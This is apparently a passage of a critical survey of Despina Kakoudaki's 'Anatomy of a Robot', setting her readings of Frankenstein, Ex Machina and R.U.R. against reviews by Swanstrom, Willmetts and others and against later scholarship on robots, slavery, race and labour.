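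Much of this was already in the book. The 2014 chapter describes the creature as unmade by "familial, social, and political rejection" and shows how Shelley's 1831 revisions turned Victor's unexplained panic into a proper religious response. The essay is more explicit about the politics. If Victor recoils because he has offended God, the creature's rejection looks necessary, and readers will ask whether Victor should have made him at all. They are then less likely to ask why Victor treats the creature so badly afterwards, or why he fails to save Justine, a servant whom the authorities hang for a murder the creature committed. Shelley's new introduction encourages this focus on origins by setting out to explain how a young girl came to think of "so very hideous an idea".

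Kakoudaki contrasts *Frankenstein* with *Caleb Williams* (1794), by Shelley's father, William Godwin. In Godwin's novel, a powerful man hunts a servant across England to protect his reputation, so readers can see whose interests the injustice serves. Victor gains nothing from his cruelty and no institution requires it, so Kakoudaki thinks it remains unexplained even after Shelley's revisions.

The novel supports her main point. The villagers who attack the creature have no idea how he came to exist, and the one person who receives him kindly is a blind old man. But this also makes the rejection less mysterious than she suggests, because people are reacting to his appearance. The creature knows this, and when he reads Victor's notes, he curses him for making a monster "so hideous that even you turned from me in disgust", which is a complaint about both his construction and his rejection. The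 2014 chapter accounts for this better than the essay does, since it says that the look of artificial people often marks them as other, with tragic results for the creature.

### Kyoko and Ava

The essay adds a reading of *Ex Machina*, which came out after the book. In the film, Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to his isolated house to test a robot called Ava. The test is loosely based on Alan Turing's, in which a judge tries to identify a hidden machine by its typed answers. Caleb, however, can see that Ava is a machine. She has a woman's face and hands, but much of her body is transparent and shows the electronics inside.

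Nathan also has a servant, Kyoko, who cooks, cleans, dances and sleeps with him. She never speaks, and Nathan says this is because she doesn't know English. Caleb takes her for human, and Kakoudaki says the audience does too. Later Kyoko peels back her skin and shows him the machinery underneath.

Kakoudaki argues that Kyoko has already passed a more worldly test than the one Caleb is giving Ava. She passes because she fits a stereotype of the young Asian woman as silent, sexually available domestic help, so nobody wonders why she says nothing. She would probably fail Turing's version, since she has no language. Ava, Kakoudaki says, is acting the part of an android. Nathan could have given her a complete skin, as he did Kyoko, but then Caleb would have had nothing to test.

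It seems generous to say that Kyoko passes a test, since Caleb and the audience ask so little of her, but that strengthens Kakoudaki's case. Nathan treats Kyoko with the same contempt before and after the audience learns that she is a robot. Andrew Martin worked for two centuries, and finally gave up his life, to get people to call him human, but being taken for human did nothing to protect Kyoko.

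Ava and Kyoko attack Nathan together, and he smashes half of Kyoko's face before he dies. Ava then opens a closet full of his earlier robot women, takes an arm and some skin, most of it from an Asian model, and covers her machinery with them. She puts on a white dress and heels, locks Caleb in and leaves for the city as a white woman. She doesn't repair any of the other robots or take them with her.

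## How have reviewers and later scholars judged the book?

Lisa Swanstrom, then at Florida Atlantic University, wrote the most detailed review of *Anatomy of a Robot*, published in the July 2015 issue of *Science Fiction Studies*. She admired the book but had serious doubts about how Kakoudaki chose and handled her material.

Swanstrom calls the *Frankenstein* chapter fresh and original, which she considers no small feat given how often critics have discussed the novel. She is especially persuaded by the point that Shelley repeatedly applies words for coming to life and becoming lifeless to both Victor and the creature, so that the two begin to seem alike. She also credits the chapter with showing that coming to life matters more to an artificial person's identity than closely resembling a human. Above all, she praises Kakoudaki for showing that the robot, which seems entirely modern, has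 a pre-modern history bound up with our own.

### The choice of periods

Kakoudaki promises a transhistorical account, but Swanstrom finds the book "more selectively historic than it is transhistoric" and often can't see why one text or period gets more attention than another. The criticism is awkward for Kakoudaki, whose own introduction accuses earlier critics of neglecting history.

Kakoudaki's reasons for studying stereotypes offer a partial answer. To show that the same features recur whatever the setting, she needs examples from far apart in time, and she can leave gaps between them. She is also open about starting "from the middle of things" with *Frankenstein* and then working backwards, so readers should not expect that chapter to be a chronicle.

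But a structuralist still has to explain where the examples come from. Propp worked through a fixed set of a hundred fairy tales, so a tale that broke the pattern would have shown up. Kakoudaki chooses her own examples, so a reader can't tell how many cases that didn't fit she passed over. This matters most for her claims about frequency, such as the claim that artificial children are rare. Her selection is enough to show that the pattern is old, but it can't show how common the exceptions are.

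### Old patterns and present problems

Swanstrom also complains that Kakoudaki's search for "isomorphic" stories (those with the same underlying shape) often shuts out more urgent contemporary questions. She finds this surprising because Kakoudaki clearly cares about such questions, and she calls the chapter on slavery timely.

Kakoudaki had much to say about the present on The Kojo Nnamdi Show a year earlier. She followed a discussion of robot slaves by saying that slavery is "quite active in the world right now", and she also discussed the recent decline of the robot uprising plot. A critic has to know that plot well to notice that writers are abandoning it, so her structural work does help her discuss the present.

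The framework doesn't explain why the change happened, though, so for causes Kakoudaki turns to the Cold War or, for "The Bicentennial Man", to the state of civil rights in 1976. These are ordinary historical explanations that owe little to Propp or Lévi-Strauss. Swanstrom seems right about the framework but a little hard on the book, since Kakoudaki steps outside the framework when she needs to. Still, her remark about present-day slavery is undeveloped, and pursuing it would take another kind of study.

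### One word for two kinds of oppression

Swanstrom's most serious objection is to the term "metalfacing". She points out that Kakoudaki reads "The Bicentennial Man" as an allegory of American slavery and then moves on to *R.U.R.*, a satire about class under capitalism. Swanstrom accepts that both readings can be right, but she thinks that using one term for both loses the differences between them. She also objects that the term "erases racial difference" even though it refers to blackface.

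Kakoudaki does consider factory work in her introduction, which treats *R.U.R.* as an allegory of industrial labour. On the radio she also distinguished ancient slavery from the later, hereditary kind. But Swanstrom is asking for a distinction between slavery and wage labour. A factory worker in 1920 might be desperately poor, but he could leave his job, and his employer couldn't sell his children.

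A better defence is that the robots are slaves within the play, whatever they stand for outside it, because Rossum's company manufactures them, sells them and pays them nothing. Swanstrom therefore goes too far in calling the two forms of oppression "wholly distinct". Čapek exaggerates the condition of workers by turning them into property, much as socialists did when they spoke of wage slavery.

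Even so, such an exaggeration works only if the audience remembers that workers and slaves are different, and a shared label makes that harder. The order of the chapter adds to the difficulty. By Swanstrom's account it opens with Asimov and comes to *R.U.R.* later, although the play is 56 years older, so readers already have American slavery in mind when they reach the Czech satire. Kakoudaki could have kept "metalfacing" for stories like Asimov's, in which a robot's visible body stands in for skin colour, and found another word for Čapek's robots, who aren't made of metal.

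### The missing books

Swanstrom also complains that Kakoudaki engages strangely little with other scholars. Kakoudaki mentions the historian Jessica Riskin's *Science in the Age of Sensibility* (2002) only very briefly, and Swanstrom thinks two machines from it deserved more attention. One is the "birthing machine", a life-size model that the eighteenth-century French midwife Madame du Coudray used to teach delivery. The other is Jacques Vaucanson's mechanical duck, which appeared to digest its food and excrete it.

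Du Coudray's model and Vaucanson's duck would both have complicated Kakoudaki's argument. The model let a roomful of students see and handle much of natural birth, which Kakoudaki treats as hidden from view. The duck fascinated audiences even though it produced droppings, which is a problem for her idea that mechanical bodies attract people by being clean.

Kakoudaki's definition partly excuses her, since it leaves out real machines, including a mechanical duck. But these machines are still evidence of what people thought machines and bodies had in common, which is the subject of her second chapter.

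Swanstrom also notes that the slavery chapter never mentions Kevin LaGrandeur's *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture* (2012), which is subtitled *Artificial Slaves* and, like Kakoudaki's book, goes back to Aristotle. It's hard to find a reason for the omission in Kakoudaki's argument, but it may be due to timing, since LaGrandeur's book came out only about two years before hers.

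Swanstrom is less persuasive when she asks for a proper discussion of Jane Bennett's *Vibrant Matter* (2010), a work of political theory about the power of non-living things to affect the world, instead of a passing reference to "thing criticism". Kakoudaki is writing about what people do with imaginary beings, so she can reasonably leave out the powers of actual matter.

### Shorter notices

*Choice*, a magazine that advises academic libraries on what to buy, rated the book "Highly recommended". In the extract that Kakoudaki's distributor reprints, the reviewer praises the book's historical depth and its coverage of "all of recorded history". Swanstrom found that same coverage patchy, though a librarian deciding whether to order the book has less reason to worry about how it selects its examples.

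Gregory Hampton of Howard University reviewed Kakoudaki's book for *Technology and Culture* in October 2016. He had recently published his own book on the subject, *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015). *Beyond the Command* (2021), a paper on the design of social machines, quotes his view that robots, like enslaved Africans, "occupy a liminal status between human and tool". In his book, Hampton shares Kakoudaki's interest in slavery, but he also expects robots to become the slaves of the future and thinks this will probably harm society as a whole.

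Geoff Willmetts, editor of SFcrowsnest, reviewed the book there in December 2014 and thought Kakoudaki had "swallowed a dictionary". He wasn't sure she had got her message across, although she had given him some ideas for stories. He also questioned whether Frankenstein's creature and the golem belonged in a book about robots, and thought she had underestimated how much of the hero's body is replaced in Frederik Pohl's novel *Man Plus*.

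Willmetts bases his doubt about reading Asimov's robots as Black labour mainly on his memory of the stories. His comment on Andrew Martin is more revealing. He suspects that a robot like Andrew would never exist, because its programmers wouldn't give it the option of independence. Kakoudaki spends the whole book trying to get readers to stop asking whether such a robot would exist. Willmetts, an experienced science fiction editor, still asked after finishing it, either because the habit is very strong or because he was right about the prose.

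The publisher also printed endorsements from two scholars. Sherryl Vint calls the book "essential for anyone interested in our long history with created others", and Teresa Heffernan calls it "a refreshing intervention in the field". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these carry less weight than independent reviews.

### Robots that people actually build

Among later works, Kwakkel's thesis on robot fiction draws on the book's slavery chapter. Amelia DeFalco's *Reading Robots* (2025) relies on the book less but provides a better test of it. DeFalco is a literary scholar who studies care robots and has visited the laboratories that develop them. She lists Kakoudaki among the critics who have established the study of robot fiction, and cites her on the history of automata and how fictional robots look.

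DeFalco also quotes Kakoudaki's remark that artificial people "participate in ontological, political, and existential debates". She applies it to cyborgs, androids and other hybrids, which she then sets aside to concentrate on robots. This makes Kakoudaki's category too narrow, because it leaves out robots, which are among Kakoudaki's main examples.

DeFalco argues that robot fiction and robot design shape each other so thoroughly that engineers should learn to interpret robots as critics interpret texts. She has good evidence that fiction affects engineering. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh traces his love of robots to seeing *Star Wars* in 1977. Another roboticist, Alan Winfield, calls fiction both a blessing and a curse, because it inspires his field but leads the public to expect far more than engineers can deliver. Kakoudaki could accept all of this, since her own account of Elektro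 already assumes that fiction shaped the machine.

Kakoudaki has more difficulty explaining influence in the other direction, from real robots to fictional ones. DeFalco's example is *Robot and Frank* (2012), whose makers based the robot's appearance on Honda's ASIMO. Kakoudaki had used ASIMO as the end of a misleading history that runs from fictional robots to real ones. DeFalco sees it as part of a loop, in which Honda named a robot after Asimov and a film then copied the robot's appearance. Honda's official explanation of the name makes the first step doubtful, but the second is enough for DeFalco's argument.

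In the film, Frank is a retired burglar with a failing memory, and his son Hunter gets him a robot carer. Hunter calls the robot a slave. Frank loses his temper when he thinks his daughter is treating it like one. Near the end, the robot urges Frank to wipe its memory because the data could expose him as a thief, and it goes limp in his arms when he does. DeFalco sees here an old plot in which a faithful servant dies for his master, and compares the robot to a Hollywood stock character, the Black man whose special powers exist to rescue a white hero.

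So Honda contributed a small white body with a blank visor, and the story came from a much older tradition, as Kakoudaki would expect. *I Am Mother* (2019), another of DeFalco's examples, fits Kakoudaki's argument even better. In the film, a hulking metal robot raises a girl from an embryo while killing the humans who fall short of its standards. As DeFalco observes, nobody has yet designed a robot to preserve the human species, so the film can't depend on the audience having met one.

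But Kakoudaki also claims that artificial people are powerful because they are unreal, and *Robot and Frank* counts against that. If she were right, making the robot look like a real Honda product should have weakened the film, but it more likely helped. Many viewers have worried about an ageing parent, and a robot they might really encounter gives them a reason to care how Frank treats it. Kakoudaki's claim explains the plot's structure better than it explains the audience's interest in it.

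DeFalco's discussion of servitude creates a different difficulty, because it makes it harder for Kakoudaki to keep fictional and actual robots apart. DeFalco criticises the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who has argued that "Robots should be slaves", meaning servants that people own and that are not people. DeFalco replies that nobody can borrow the word "slave" without its history of racial violence, and that whoever designs a robot as a slave is also designing a human master. *Beyond the Command* makes a similar case against building machines to be subservient. Kakoudaki had used works of fiction to trace the fantasy of a slave whom nobody could free, but her analysis also applies surprisingly well to Bryson's proposal, which is about actual machines.

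In Louisa Hall's novel *Speak* (2015), DeFalco also finds robots changing people in a way that Kakoudaki's four elements don't really cover. Children become so attached to robot companions called babybots that adults confiscate the robots. The children then begin to stutter and stiffen, and gradually lose feeling in their bodies. Hall hardly describes the babybots. A reader can still ask whether they count as people, but DeFalco is more interested in how living with them has changed the children.

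### Labour and race in later books

Two later books deal with the subjects on which Swanstrom most criticised Kakoudaki. In *The Robotic Imaginary* (2018), Jennifer Rhee studies how fictional and real robots have developed together. Her examples date from the mid-twentieth century onwards, and she arranges them by type of work: care, housework, emotional labour and drone warfare. Leah Horgan explains in her review that Rhee asks whom people dehumanise when they make machines seem human.

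Rhee and Kakoudaki differ most clearly in their readings of *The Stepford Wives*. Kakoudaki sees the wives as people whom their husbands have turned into objects. Rhee sees this too, but she also notices that the story leaves out the working-class women of colour whose labour supports such comfortable households. Swanstrom thought "metalfacing" blurred this sort of distinction.

Rhee's categories are also easy for other critics to borrow. In *Uncanny Faces* (2021), Débora Madrid draws on them to sort the robots in the film *Autómata* (2014). The builders are yellow with black stripes and the nurses are white, while Cleo, a sex worker, has a wig, breasts and a humanlike mask. Madrid finds that robots look more human when their jobs bring them closer to people. She cites Rhee and two other scholars on the connection between robots and slavery, but not Kakoudaki.

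Dustin Abnet's *The American Robot* covers only the United States. Michael Kramer writes in *Robotic History* that Abnet distinguishes the "mechanized human", a symbol of workers degraded by industrial production, from the "humanized robot". These labels would separate Čapek's factory workers from Andrew Martin fairly easily, but both would apply to a robot like Primus in *R.U.R.*, who starts as merchandise and ends up falling in love.
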